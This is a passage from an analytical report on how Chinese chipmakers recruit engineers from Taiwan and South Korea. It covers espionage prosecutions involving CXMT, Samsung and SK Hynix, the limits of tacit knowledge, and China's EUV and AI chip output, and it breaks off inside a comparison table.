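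Beijing rejects the whole campaign. In 2022 Ma Xiaoguang, a spokesman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, called the raids politically motivated and accused Taiwan's ruling party of "smearing and intimidating" mainland companies. The article on 凤凰网 argues that Taiwan's use of administrative power to lock engineers in won't stop them from moving to where the rewards are higher.

Hui He offers a milder version of this argument. She says that Chinese companies hired staff in Taiwan, as they did in South Korea and the United States, to gain access to products and customers, and that Western and Taiwanese chip companies also hire local people in China. This is a fair point about hiring in general, but it doesn't explain why a company hiring on ordinary terms would tell a designer in Hsinchu that it was American. The ban on Chinese investment in chip design probably does. Critics can reasonably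 object to the ban, but the concealment also kept engineers from knowing whom they worked for.

### The July 2026 indictment

*Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) reports that prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees in July 2026, accusing them of stealing confidential chip technology to pass to China. This was the first China-linked prosecution over national core key technologies.

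*Taiwan probes 17 China-funded firms over high-tech talent poaching* (2026), an AFP report carried by BSS, mentions only one former TSMC employee, who may be the main defendant. It says the employee tried to leak the technology to China but names no company or agency as the intended recipient. Neither account links the case to Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance, or shows that the technology reached China. In early August, a court had yet to test the charges.

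An earlier TSMC case, from 2025, concerned the company's 2 nm process and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. In January 2026 DIGITIMES reported that prosecutors had filed a supplementary indictment against three more suspects and Tokyo Electron. The case had no Chinese recipient, so it is not evidence of Chinese recruitment.

### Why investigations don't show how many engineers left

The official counts of investigations are hard to reconcile. A bureau investigator told AFP in August 2025 that there were "around 25 to 30" every year. Over six years that would be 150 to 180, which fits the total of 166. But Edwards also reports that the bureau raided 100 companies in 2021. If each raid were one case, that would leave only 66 for the other five years, or about 13 a year. Most likely, one investigation can cover several companies, or some raids did not lead to a case in the total.

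Changes in the numbers are also hard to interpret, because the bureau has not released enough detail to show whether the drop since 2021 reflects fewer violations or fewer raids. If Hui He is right that poaching has slowed, the large sweeps of 2025 and 2026 took place while the problem was shrinking.

The number of engineers involved is unknown for most cases. Three of the larger operations reportedly recruited at least 24, 50 and 70 people, an average of 48. If all 166 cases were that large, they would involve about 8,000 engineers. If the average were ten, the total would be 1,660. The number of people investigators question is not a reliable count of engineers either, since it can include managers, office staff and nominees.

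Most importantly, the bureau's investigations don't measure how many engineers leave Taiwan. They can include engineers who work in hidden offices in Taiwan, and may miss those who lawfully resign from TSMC and move to Shanghai. Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director who became SMIC's co-chief executive, moved years before the bureau's campaign began. To measure departures, researchers would need employment or tax records that track engineers between employers, including those who later return.

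## Hiring engineers from South Korea

Chinese companies recruit in South Korea mainly for memory expertise, because engineers at SK Hynix and Samsung know how to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China's CXMT has struggled with. Most of the Koreans in the known cases moved to China, unlike the staff of the hidden offices in Taiwan.

### How many have gone

In October 2026 Choi Soo-jin, a People Power Party lawmaker, criticised South Korea's industry ministry for failing to keep proper statistics on chip engineers who take jobs abroad, according to 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 삼성·SK 반도체 핵심인력 27명 중국행…산업부는 이직 통계조차 없어*. Her office made its own count from LinkedIn and similar sources. It found 27 veterans of Samsung and SK Hynix who had moved to CXMT, as 성 (2026) reports in *연봉 2배" 中CXMT 이직한 삼성·SK맨 27명, 딱 1명만 잔류... 뿔뿔이 '퇴사'*.

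They had spent an average of 15.4 years at the Korean companies. Eight were circuit designers, and at least 17 of the 27 came from manufacturing. Of those 17, seven worked in process integration (getting hundreds of production steps to work together), eight worked on individual steps and equipment or on yield and defects, and two specialised in advanced packaging. The more recent recruits include HBM designers and packaging engineers, which fits CXMT's current needs.

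Only one of the 27 still works at CXMT, and the average stay was 2.9 years. That suggests CXMT uses Korean engineers for a few years and then lets them go, but LinkedIn is a poor place to test this. People who work at CXMT have good reason to keep quiet about it, while those who have left and want a new job have to account for their years there. *CXMT's South Korean hiring spree* (Chen, 2026) reports that industry sources conservatively put the number of South Korean engineers at CXMT at more than 200. If they are right, the LinkedIn search found fewer than one in 200 of those there now.

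Even if CXMT employed 200 Koreans and all of them worked in research and development, they would make up less than 3 percent of its research and development staff, which grew from 2,606 at the end of 2022 to 7,491 in June 2026.

Seven of those who left CXMT joined other Chinese chip companies, including Huawei's Hong Kong research centre and its chip unit, HiSilicon. This is one of the few pieces of evidence that a company designing AI processors has hired Korean-trained engineers. The evidence does not involve Alibaba or ByteDance.

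The flash storage maker YMTC has hired from the same companies. *中 YMTC 핵심에 삼성·SK 출신···반도체 '인재 전쟁'에 성과급 파동* (강, 2026) reports that former Samsung and SK Hynix staff are among YMTC's key personnel. According to YMTC's listing documents, some of them came from the Korean companies' subsidiaries in China, so they may never have worked in South Korea.

### Offers, stepping stones and a fertiliser company

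Headhunters' offers obtained by Choi's office promised raises of 60 to 100 percent, three to five years of guaranteed employment, rented housing and help with children's school costs. The job guarantee may matter as much as the salary to an engineer in his fifties.

The people in the criminal cases were paid more. CXMT offered its early Korean recruits at least twice their old salary after tax and guaranteed some of them up to 3 billion won (about $2 million), according to *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), which relays reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. Prosecutors say three members of a later development team received 1.5 billion to 3 billion won over four to six years, or three to five times their Samsung pay. That works out at 250 million to 750 million won a year. These sums probably don't represent ordinary offers, since prosecutors concentrate on the most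 important recruits.

Recruitment also runs through personal contacts. Jeon, a Samsung veteran whose case is described below, joined CXMT after an interpreter for its chief technology officer suggested it. Another early recruit, former Samsung department head Kim, then appears to have used high salaries to attract many technical staff from Samsung and its affiliates, according to Choi (2025) in the Financial News.

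Korean chip companies often have engineers promise not to join a competitor for one or two years after they leave. Fifteen of the 27 engineers in the LinkedIn count left for equipment or materials suppliers, foreign companies or universities before joining CXMT. Choi's office suspects that some of them took these jobs to stay employed until the ban ran out. Dates on a CV can't show whether they did, because people also move from Samsung to a supplier for ordinary reasons.

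Some of CXMT's methods were clearly meant to hide the hiring. 채 reports that some Koreans joined under the name of a fertiliser company CXMT had set up, and that some travelled through other cities to Hefei, where CXMT is based. Executives used the code name Yellow Mountain for Samsung. Jeon admitted in court that staff had been given security instructions. Staff were to check whether anyone from Samsung or South Korea's intelligence service was nearby, and to send four hearts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat if the authorities arrested them or barred them from entering the country.

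### The Samsung recipe at CXMT

The largest case concerns Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process, which news reports often call "10-nanometer-class", a term that covers anything from 10 to 19 nm. Samsung spent about five years and 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing it, and in 2016 became the first company to produce such memory.

The case centres on a process recipe plan, a document that lists, in order, the roughly 600 steps for making the chip, with the machine and conditions for each. According to TechSpot, Jeon testified that CXMT lacked basic laboratory facilities when it started and never planned to do independent research, and that its executives wanted Samsung's recipe from the beginning.

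Prosecutors say that in September 2016 a Samsung engineer named Park, who was about to join CXMT, copied the process information by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook. The process has about 600 steps, or around 50 per page, which leaves room for their order and main settings but hardly for full documentation. Handwriting leaves no trace in a company's computer system. Investigators found out in 2022, while looking into a leak of technology from a Korean equipment maker, when they seized a server containing a presentation file with photographs of Samsung's recipe. Park is still in China, and Interpol has issued a red notice for him.

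DIGITIMES dates Kim's indictment to January 2024 and Jeon's to May 2025. In October 2025 prosecutors charged a second group, led by a former Samsung employee named Yang. Reuters' *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (2025) reports that prosecutors announced ten indictments in December, with five of the defendants in custody, and said the leak had helped prepare the way for China's HBM. A better DRAM process helps in making the dies for an HBM stack, but not in stacking them.

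Courts have convicted Kim and Jeon. Kim, CXMT's first head of development, received seven years at his first trial and six on appeal. The Supreme Court sent the case back in February 2026, and a retrial in April raised the sentence to six years and four months, with a fine of 200 million won, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China'*. Jeon also received seven years, in April 2026, but an appeal court cut this to five in October, as 이 (2026) reports in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*.

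Jeon's evidence is useful but needs some care. He joined Samsung in 1987 from a technical high school and worked there for 28 years, estimating the cost of factory equipment. He denied the charges throughout his first trial, but on appeal he apologised to Samsung and said he was "100 percent" certain that CXMT's recipe was Samsung's. In 2018 CXMT had ordered all the equipment for a production line at once, for 1.5 trillion won, and he argued that no company would take that risk without a recipe it knew would work.

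This is a reasonable inference from someone who spent his career on equipment budgets, but he did not claim to have compared the two recipes, and he was a defendant hoping for a shorter sentence. According to 이, he said at a hearing on 1 October that he knew nothing about the 18 nm process itself and had only suspected a leak when CXMT's recipe changed. Both statements can be true if he first suspected a leak and the 2018 order then convinced him.

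The change he was asked about is better evidence. CXMT's first plan had 536 steps. Prosecutors say it grew to 615 after the company hired a specialist in ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. 채 credits Park, a process architect, with completing the recipe, and says the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards. An independent development team would normally keep adding, dropping and reordering steps for a long time as it learned what worked.

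Most of the other defendants deny knowing that the recipe came from Samsung illegally. They say Korean engineers put it together from their combined experience and memory. Jeon told the first court that engineers could rebuild such a recipe from memory, but on appeal he said this was impossible. The notebook and the photographs are evidence against the claim that the whole recipe came from memory, but they don't show that each defendant knew about them.

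### Choi Jinseog and the Chengdu factory

Choi Jinseog was much more senior. According to SamMobile, he did important work on DRAM at Samsung, moved to SK Hynix in 2001, and founded the chip company Chengdu Gaozhen with a local Chinese government in 2020.

Prosecutors accuse Choi and others of using stolen Samsung technology at Chengdu Gaozhen, which cost Samsung more than 4 trillion won to develop. Asia Business Daily reports that they believe the technology cut the company's development time from the usual four or five years to 18 months. In return, Choi allegedly received shares worth 86 billion won (about $62 million) and 1.8 billion won in pay. Nearly all of this was in shares, which would have been worth little if the factory failed. A court ordered his detention in September 2024, by which time the case involved more than 30 other researchers, according to Chiang and Wu's *Former Samsung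 executive leaks DRAM technology to China*.

In a separate trial, prosecutors accuse him of stealing blueprints and cleanroom data to build a copy of a Samsung factory in Xi'an, China. The cleanroom data describe the conditions a plant needs for production. The claims described here in both cases are allegations, not court findings.

The Chengdu case differs from the CXMT case in that Choi was a founder. Salary offers and bans on joining a competitor played little part. A local government that wanted a memory industry could get one by backing a single well-connected executive, who would then recruit the engineers.

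### SK Hynix material and Huawei

Two former SK Hynix employees took material in connection with jobs at Huawei. Both cases date from 2022, and both ended in convictions.

In the first case, a Chinese employee of SK hynix printed about 4,000 pages on solutions to chip manufacturing problems shortly before she moved to Huawei. Sohail's *Former SK hynix Employee Has Been Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* reports that the trial court also fined her about $15,000. In May 2025 an appeal court raised the sentence to five years and the fine to 30 million won (about $21,500), according to LatestLY's *SK Hynix Ex-Employee Sentenced to 5 Years in Prison*. A file of solved problems is valuable to a new factory because it records what went wrong and how engineers fixed it, which a recipe leaves out. Huawei was then starting to build its own manufacturing network, but the reports do not cover what happened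 to the pages.

The second case involves a man named Kim, who is not connected to the CXMT case. He worked at SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiary and had a job offer from HiSilicon. According to the indictment, he used his iPad to take 77 photographs of material on hybrid bonding, a technique for future HBM, as Asia Business Daily's *[Exclusive] Ex-SK Hynix Employee Took 77 Photos of HBM Technology on iPad* reported.

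HiSilicon's interest in Kim mostly concerned image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in cameras, and he used confidential material on them in his CV. Prosecutors did not allege in the indictment that he had passed the hybrid bonding material directly to a Chinese company. That material seems to have covered an early form of the technique, for image sensors and flash memory. Huawei now plans to use wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding in its own HBM, but there is no evidence that the photographs contributed to this.

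Asia Business Daily's *Former SK hynix Employee Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months* reports that the trial court convicted Kim of leaking trade secrets but acquitted him on the hybrid bonding charge, because the technology did not fully meet the legal definition of "advanced technology". In August 2026 an appeal court also sentenced him to 18 months. Seoul Shinmun's *중국이 무섭게 추격하는데…SK하이닉스 비밀 빼낸 전 직원의 형량* (2026) reports that the court held that judges must decide whether a technology is advanced by its status at the time of the offence. This is awkward for prosecutors because recruiters are most interested in techniques that will matter in five years, and those may not yet qualify for the stronger protection when someone takes them.

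### The law and the sentences

South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act restricts the disclosure abroad of "national core technology", which covers technologies whose loss could seriously harm the country's economy or security, including Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process. Prosecutors in the CXMT case also used the Unfair Competition Prevention and Trade Secret Protection Act, according to *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025). Trade secret law applies whether or not the government considers the information important. This is how a court convicted the second SK Hynix employee but acquitted him of the more serious charge.

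| Defendant | Chinese company | First sentence | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, formerly of Samsung | CXMT | 7 years | 6 years 4 months (April 2026) |
| Jeon, formerly of Samsung | CXMT | 7 years | 5 years (October 2026) |
| Chinese former SK Hynix employee | Huawei | 18 months | 5 years (May 2025) |
| Kim, formerly of SK Hynix | HiSilicon (job offer) | 18 months | 18 months (August 2026) |

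The Supreme Court's ruling on the first Kim added only four months to the sentence, but it may affect other cases. According to Asia Today, the lower courts had treated some acts involving trade secrets as a single offence, and the Supreme Court said they were separate crimes. Courts must therefore reach separate verdicts on obtaining a secret, using it and passing it to someone else.

Critics often complain that such sentences are too light to deter anyone, and the pay involved partly supports them. Jeon received 2.9 billion won from CXMT over six years, about a tenth of it in stock options, according to PC Gamer. A fine like Kim's 200 million won would have taken 7 percent of that. But the prison terms in the CXMT cases are long, and appeal courts have raised sentences as well as cut them. In June 2026 an appeal court upheld the prison term of a researcher who supplied a Chinese company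 with wafer-polishing technology and staff after missing a promotion, according to Edaily's *승진 탈락하자…반도체 기술·인력 중국에 넘긴 연구원, 2심도 실형* (2026). Seoul Shinmun reports that the judges called the crime planned and organised and gave his accomplices longer terms than the first court had.

Samsung and SK Hynix have more difficulty preventing leaks through suppliers, because the people involved don't work for them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a vice president at an SK Hynix partner company who leaked SK Hynix's technology to a Chinese competitor, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prison Sentence Finalized for Vice President of SK hynix Partner Company*.

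Companies can also ask a civil court to stop a former employee from working for a rival. In July 2026 a court barred two former Samsung flash memory designers from working for SK Hynix or its affiliates until 30 April 2027, as Wang (2026) reports in *South Korean court bars former Samsung NAND designers*. Such an order is easy to enforce when both companies are Korean, as they were here, but much harder to enforce against an engineer who already lives in Hefei and works for a Chinese company.

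### What the loss figures measure

Prosecutors' often-quoted loss figures in these cases mix several quantities. The 1.6 trillion won in the CXMT case and the 4 trillion won in the Chengdu case are what Samsung spent on development. Samsung still has the technology, so these sums are closer to the thief's savings than to Samsung's loss. Those savings are uncertain too, because the thief still has to make the process work. CXMT did not begin mass production at 18 nm until 2023, almost seven years after Park is said to have filled his notebook.

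Prosecutors also estimate that the CXMT leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won (about $3.6 billion) in sales in a single year. 채 gives the year as 2024, while Domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage* gives it as 2025. Any such estimate depends on how much Samsung is assumed to have sold if CXMT had not had the recipe. For example, if Samsung would have won 40 percent of the sales that CXMT made because of the leak, those sales would have to total 12.5 trillion won for Samsung to have lost 5 trillion, unless the estimate also counts the lower prices Samsung got for memory it did sell. Samsung's lost profit would be smaller than its lost sales, because it would have had to pay to make the chips.

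The broadest figure, for the whole country, is tens of trillions of won. It depends on how the memory market develops over many years and on how soon CXMT would have caught up without the recipe, which nobody knows.

### The right to leave

Most engineers' moves to China never lead to a court case, and there is no reason to think that most involve theft. In an iNews24 column, *반도체 기술 지키려면 '사람'부터 붙잡아야*, 권 (2026) points out that people are free to choose their work and that Micron and Nvidia also recruit in South Korea. Few people would call it a leak when a Samsung engineer joins Micron, even though Micron competes with Samsung in HBM more directly than CXMT does.

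The column also quotes Kim Hyung-joon, who heads a national chip research programme, as saying that people used to leave with files but now leave with what they have memorised. Tighter security at Samsung and SK Hynix has probably caused some of this change. The shift makes prosecutors' work harder because there may be no copied file to find.

Engineers may leave South Korea for ordinary reasons such as money. The Bank of Korea surveyed about 2,700 researchers with advanced degrees in 2025, and 42.9 percent of those living in South Korea said they were considering a job abroad within three years. Money was the most common reason, at 66.7 percent. The survey was not limited to chip engineers, and many of those considering a move may not make one.

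Age also matters, because many Korean employers cut the pay of older staff in the years before retirement, under the peak wage system. An engineer may have twenty years of production experience and a falling salary when a Chinese company offers to double it. 권 suggests exempting people with critical skills from uniform retirement and pay rules, or finding them work after they retire. That would probably cost Samsung less than losing a single recipe. 강 cautions that bonuses alone don't stop people from leaving, and that working conditions and career prospects also matter.

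The judges who first sentenced Jeon similarly doubted that Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets, and they counted this in his favour. They still gave him seven years in prison because of the damage to Samsung and the country.

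## What experienced engineers bring and what they cannot replace

Much of what an experienced chip engineer knows is tacit. Engineers learn it on the job, and documents don't fully capture it. For example, after a Samsung engineer allegedly copied an 18 nm memory recipe for CXMT, the company took almost seven years to reach mass production, even with help from former Samsung staff.

### Why a written recipe is not enough

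Samsung's recipe has about 600 steps. If each step has five settings, such as temperature, pressure and time, the factory has to get 3,000 settings right. About 4.5 million pairs of settings could affect each other, far too many to test, so engineers have to know which pairs matter.

Suppose a factory makes a wire by etching a narrow trench and filling it with copper. A different etching machine, running at the recipe's settings, leaves the top of the trench slightly too narrow, so the copper closes the opening before it fills the bottom and the wire has a gap. An inexperienced team might spend weeks adjusting the copper step because the fault shows up in the copper. An engineer who has seen such gaps before will check the etch first.

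Intel addresses this problem with a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new factory reproduces the machines and settings of the factory that developed the process. A Chinese company that has to replace American machines with Chinese ones can't do this. Tom's Hardware's *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools* reports that a chip the flash memory maker YMTC made with Chinese tools had 70 fewer layers than an earlier version. Bloomberg and TechInsights attributed the reduction largely to lower yield. YMTC said the reduction had nothing to do with the yield of any specific equipment.

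### What hired engineers do

For *The relationship between technological learning by hiring and innovation*, Jeon (2021) interviewed managers at 14 Chinese chip companies and engineers those companies had hired. (This Jeon is not the CXMT defendant of the same name.) The interviewees agreed that people with experience of a technology save time, mostly because they know which approaches fail. One foundry engineer thought such a person could get a new technology working in about half a year.

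Experienced engineers can save a lot of time because each experiment is slow. If a trial wafer takes three months to go through the factory, a team that tries six wrong approaches before the right one needs 21 months. An engineer who can rule out four of them in advance cuts this to nine months. Real factories test several approaches at once, so they save less time.

Process integration calls for broader experience. Foundries usually add a new material or method to an existing process rather than replace it all at once, and engineers have to make the addition work with the steps before and after it. One foundry in Jeon's study had no experience with metal gates, a part of the transistor that it needed at 28 nm, so it recruited people for this kind of work.

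One engineer described diagnosing yield problems by working backwards from a bad test result to the production step that had caused it. Another specialised in inspection and measurement tools. His employer already had the technology but didn't understand well enough how to use it to improve yield.

A lone expert can do only part of this. Because poaching a whole team attracts attention, Chinese companies usually hire one or two people from a leading firm and then build a team around them. Training that team takes time. Some of the hired engineers complained that local staff did not follow specifications and standard procedures, which caused problems on the production line. Local managers and engineers did not mention this problem.

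If the new employer lacks the facilities for a recruit's speciality, the recruit may have to work on the company's existing process instead. Jeon also found that senior engineers could feel insecure among their new colleagues, which made them less willing to share what they knew.

The interviews are good evidence of what recruits do but weaker evidence of how much they achieve, because many interviewees were judging their own usefulness and the study did not compare yields before and after the recruits arrived. The finding about teams is more convincing because a local director also said that experts work inefficiently without capable support.

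### What patents show about engineers who move

Researchers can check such accounts against patent data. Song (2000), in *Technological Catching-Up of Korea and Taiwan In the Global Semiconductor Industry*, identified 28 engineers who had patented chip inventions in the United States and later did so in South Korea or Taiwan. Their 82 later patents cited 572 earlier ones. Song matched each cited patent with a control patent that the engineer had not cited, from the same technology class and about the same date.

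The engineers' former employers owned 8.39 percent of the cited patents (about 48) but 3.49 percent of the control patents (about 20), a ratio of 2.4. The difference is statistically significant, although the test treats the citations as independent and many came from the same people. Other companies in the region the engineers had left showed no significant effect. The engineers seem to have brought knowledge from their own employers, and much less from Silicon Valley as a whole.

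The result shows that engineers kept building on what they knew, but not that their new colleagues learned it or that any factory's yield improved. The sample includes only engineers with patents, so it leaves out many who run production lines.

Song's case study of Samsung comes closer to measuring influence. In 1989, 14 of the company's 36 development team leaders had worked abroad. But Samsung also invested heavily in its own research, and South Korean chip companies signed 101 technology licences between 1983 and 1988. Equipment makers gave Samsung full technical support because it was the first memory company to adopt some of their machines. Hired engineers were one of several sources of knowledge, and Chinese companies have since lost much of their access to the others.

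Knowledge can also flow back to the company that loses an engineer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot*, another study of chip patents, found that these companies became more likely to cite patents from the engineer's new employer. This may be because former colleagues stay in touch, or because the old employer pays more attention to the new one.

### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

Liang Mong-song is a prominent example of an engineer credited with his new employers' progress. AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules* reports that he worked at TSMC for nearly 20 years and left in 2009 after missing a promotion. He joined Samsung's chip design and foundry division in July 2011 and SMIC in October 2017. *Darth Vader in semiconductor industry*, a post on an industry forum, credits him with helping Samsung overtake TSMC at 14 nm and with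 leading SMIC to 7 nm.

The table gives the approximate year in which each company began volume production.

| Process | TSMC | Samsung | SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 or 40 nm | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 |
| 32 or 28 nm | 2011 | 2012 | 2015 |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | 2015 | 2019 |
| 7 nm class | 2018 | 2018 | 2021 |

Samsung caught up with TSMC after Liang arrived, but the gap was already closing. A process takes years to develop, so Samsung must have done most of the work on its 32 nm process before he joined. The timing of the 14 nm process fits his influence better.

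TSMC's lawsuit against Liang also relied on physical evidence. According to CommonWealth Magazine, a report comparing Samsung's and TSMC's chips found that a silicon-germanium part of Samsung's 28 nm transistors had a diamond shape like TSMC's, while IBM's was U-shaped. At 16 and 14 nm, the two companies' chips were so alike that structural analysis alone might not reveal who had made them. Similar structures don't prove a leak, because chipmakers take apart each other's products and buy many of the same machines. But a teardown shows the finished shape and much less about how to make it.

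Taiwan's Supreme Court ruled for TSMC in August 2015. It barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year and from disclosing TSMC's trade secrets or information about its research staff (TIPLO, *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung*, 2015). Patterson's *TSMC Wins Lawsuit Against Ex-Employee Now at Samsung* (2015) reports that the leaked secrets included 28 nm process technology. An appeal court had relied on outside experts' analysis of the two companies' processes, according to 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple's A9 chip business*. The case therefore supports the claim that Liang gave Samsung useful information, but it does not establish how many months Samsung saved.

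Liang's contribution at SMIC is harder to judge. When he arrived, Lien and Shen reported in *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?* that he was expected to help the company move to FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that foundries use at 16 nm and below. SMIC began making them in volume about two years later. But it had been working towards 14 nm since at least 2015, when it set up a joint research company with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre imec.

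The table also shows that SMIC was about four years behind TSMC both before Liang arrived and at 14 nm, and three years behind at 7 nm. He may have made little difference, or he may have kept SMIC from falling further behind, since it had to reach 7 nm without EUV machines. The dates can't settle which is true, because nobody can observe how SMIC would have done without him.

### HSMC, a factory that never opened

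The Wuhan company HSMC hired someone even more senior in 2019. Its new chief executive, Chiang Shang-yi, had led research and development at TSMC. *Billion Dollar Heist* (Boyd, 2021) translates an investigation by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which reports that HSMC promised a recruitment firm 1 million yuan for Chiang and 500,000 yuan for each factory director. Engineers followed him, some for twice their old salary. When ASML inspected the project, its staff reportedly called the engineers the best team they had seen in mainland China.

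Chiang's reputation also helped HSMC buy an ASML NXT:1980Di, a DUV scanner from the series that Chinese factories use for 7 nm chips. HSMC received the scanner in December 2019 and mortgaged it, unused, a month later for 580 million yuan.

HSMC's founders had no background in chips, and 36Kr concluded the project was a fraud. HSMC copied the plans of an old TSMC plant, but its own factory's floor was not level, the emergency power was insufficient and the ceiling was too low for the scanner. A consulting firm run by the chairwoman's brother hired engineers from other chip companies to make presentations about their previous employers' technology, and sold the presentations to HSMC. HSMC paid these engineers 150,000 to 300,000 yuan a month. The presentations were of little use to a company without a working factory.

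Chiang told Patterson (2020), in *China TSMC Rival HSMC Runs Out of Cash, Ex-CEO Says*, that he was surprised when HSMC's investors ran short of money. In early 2021, HSMC asked its remaining employees, more than 240 people, to resign, according to the South China Morning Post.

HSMC is a poor test of what its engineers could do because they never had a working production line, though it is often cited as an example of the limits of poaching. It does show that a famous recruit can attract other engineers, suppliers and public money, even to an unsound project.

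### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In the December 2025 Reuters article *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, Potkin reported on a more serious effort, in which a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen had reverse-engineered the Dutch company's EUV machines and finished a prototype in early 2025. Two anonymous sources said the machine produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

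The recruits included recently retired engineers born in China, some of whom worked under false names. Signing bonuses in the wider recruitment drive started at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Lin Nan, who once led light source technology at ASML, now works at a Shanghai institute, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The sources said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

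About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from ASML's machines while cameras record their work. They can learn a part's shape and how it fits together, but they also need to know how to manufacture it. The project has relied on parts from old ASML machines and second-hand markets, and reportedly on restricted components from Nikon and Canon.

Mirrors are the clearest example of the difficulty. Lenses absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine directs it with mirrors, each of which reflects at most about 70 percent. After ten such mirrors, 2.8 percent of the light remains. With mirrors that reflect 60 percent, only 0.6 percent would remain, and each exposure would take almost five times as long. ASML gets its optics from the German company Zeiss, so a former ASML engineer may know exactly what a mirror must do without knowing how Zeiss makes it. The Shenzhen team has struggled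 to match Zeiss's optics.

The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex unveiled a separate 15-watt EUV light source. The company claims that 90 percent of the parts are Chinese, but mass production is three to five years away, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's production machines have light sources of about 250 watts or more. With the same optics, a 15-watt source would need about 17 times as long for each exposure as a 250-watt one.

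Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. They and the 2030 date could both be right, because a prototype could make a few working chips long before a factory could use it every day. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its customers' first commercial EUV chips came in 2019. The Chinese team may need less time because it can study a machine that already works.

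### When American staff had to leave

The October 2022 rule on US persons covered their work for advanced Chinese chip factories even when it involved no American product. Earlier limits of this kind had covered only work on weapons of mass destruction, according to K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022).

The rule affected some of the industry's most senior people. Evertiq cites an estimate that 16 listed Chinese chip companies had 43 American executives. Fortune (2022) reported that the toolmaker Naura told its American employees to stop research work immediately. YMTC allowed some core employees with US citizenship to resign, according to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022). Semiconductor Digest also reported resignations at CXMT.

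Others stayed, including Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC. The company's 2022 annual report lists him as a US citizen and its 2024 report as a Chinese citizen, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). Two other Americans at AMEC lost the title of "core technical personnel" but remained employees, according to Shen's *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*. Counting resignations therefore overstates how much expertise China lost.

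Chinese chip factories also lost the help of engineers employed by their equipment suppliers. The American toolmakers Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA suspended sales and service to Chinese chipmakers, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, according to Fudzilla's *Yangtze Memory Technologies forces US employees to leave*. These engineers install and repair the machines and know how the same model behaves in many factories.

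The effect of the departures is hard to separate from that of the equipment controls, which came in the same month. YMTC launched a 232-layer memory chip in the fourth quarter of 2022, but had developed it before its American staff left. Its later chip with fewer layers could reflect the loss of people, the loss of machines or, as YMTC's denial suggests, something else. *China US Decoupling* examines a different policy, the US Entity List, and finds that companies produced fewer and weaker patents after being listed. That decline could result from losing American parts and software as well as expertise.

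### Machines, suppliers and newer processes

Chinese factories have no EUV machines, so recruits who ran them at TSMC can't use that skill, except in a project trying to build one. Their experience with transistors, materials and defects is still useful. An engineer who worked on TSMC's first 7 nm process may be more valuable to SMIC than one from a newer production line, because that process used only DUV.

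China is also trying to make its own DUV scanners. In July 2026, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reported that the state-owned company Aishengna had begun production with teams from the toolmakers SMEE and Yuliangsheng. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year. JP Morgan analysts noted that a few machines are not enough to prove reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

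Toolmakers can get that proof only from factories willing to risk wafers on unfinished machines. In May 2026, SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, and AMEC's Yin together asked Chinese chipmakers on state television for more trials on their production lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs*. Such trials let a toolmaker's engineers see faults that never appear in a laboratory, including some that will be new even to people who spent their careers at ASML.

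Recruits' knowledge also becomes outdated. An engineer who left TSMC in 2019 could have worked on its 5 nm process but had no experience of producing 2 nm chips, which use a different type of transistor. SMIC can hire someone who left more recently, but its own engineers will have to solve the problems of making finer chips without EUV, because TSMC has had no reason to solve them.

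## How far behind China's output is, and whether the gap is growing

Some published figures put China's AI chips at less than 1 percent of foreign output, while others put them ahead of Nvidia's. Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up four measures: the speed of each chip, the number of chips, the total computing power produced, and the share of sales inside China.

| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
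|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip at FP4 | 2 PFLOPS (Ascend 950) | 13.5 PFLOPS (B300) | 15% |
| Chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| Computing power produced in 2026 | 0.88 million H100 equivalents | 23 million H100 equivalents | 4% |
| Chips shipped in China, first half of 2026 | 572,000 | 678,000 | 84% |

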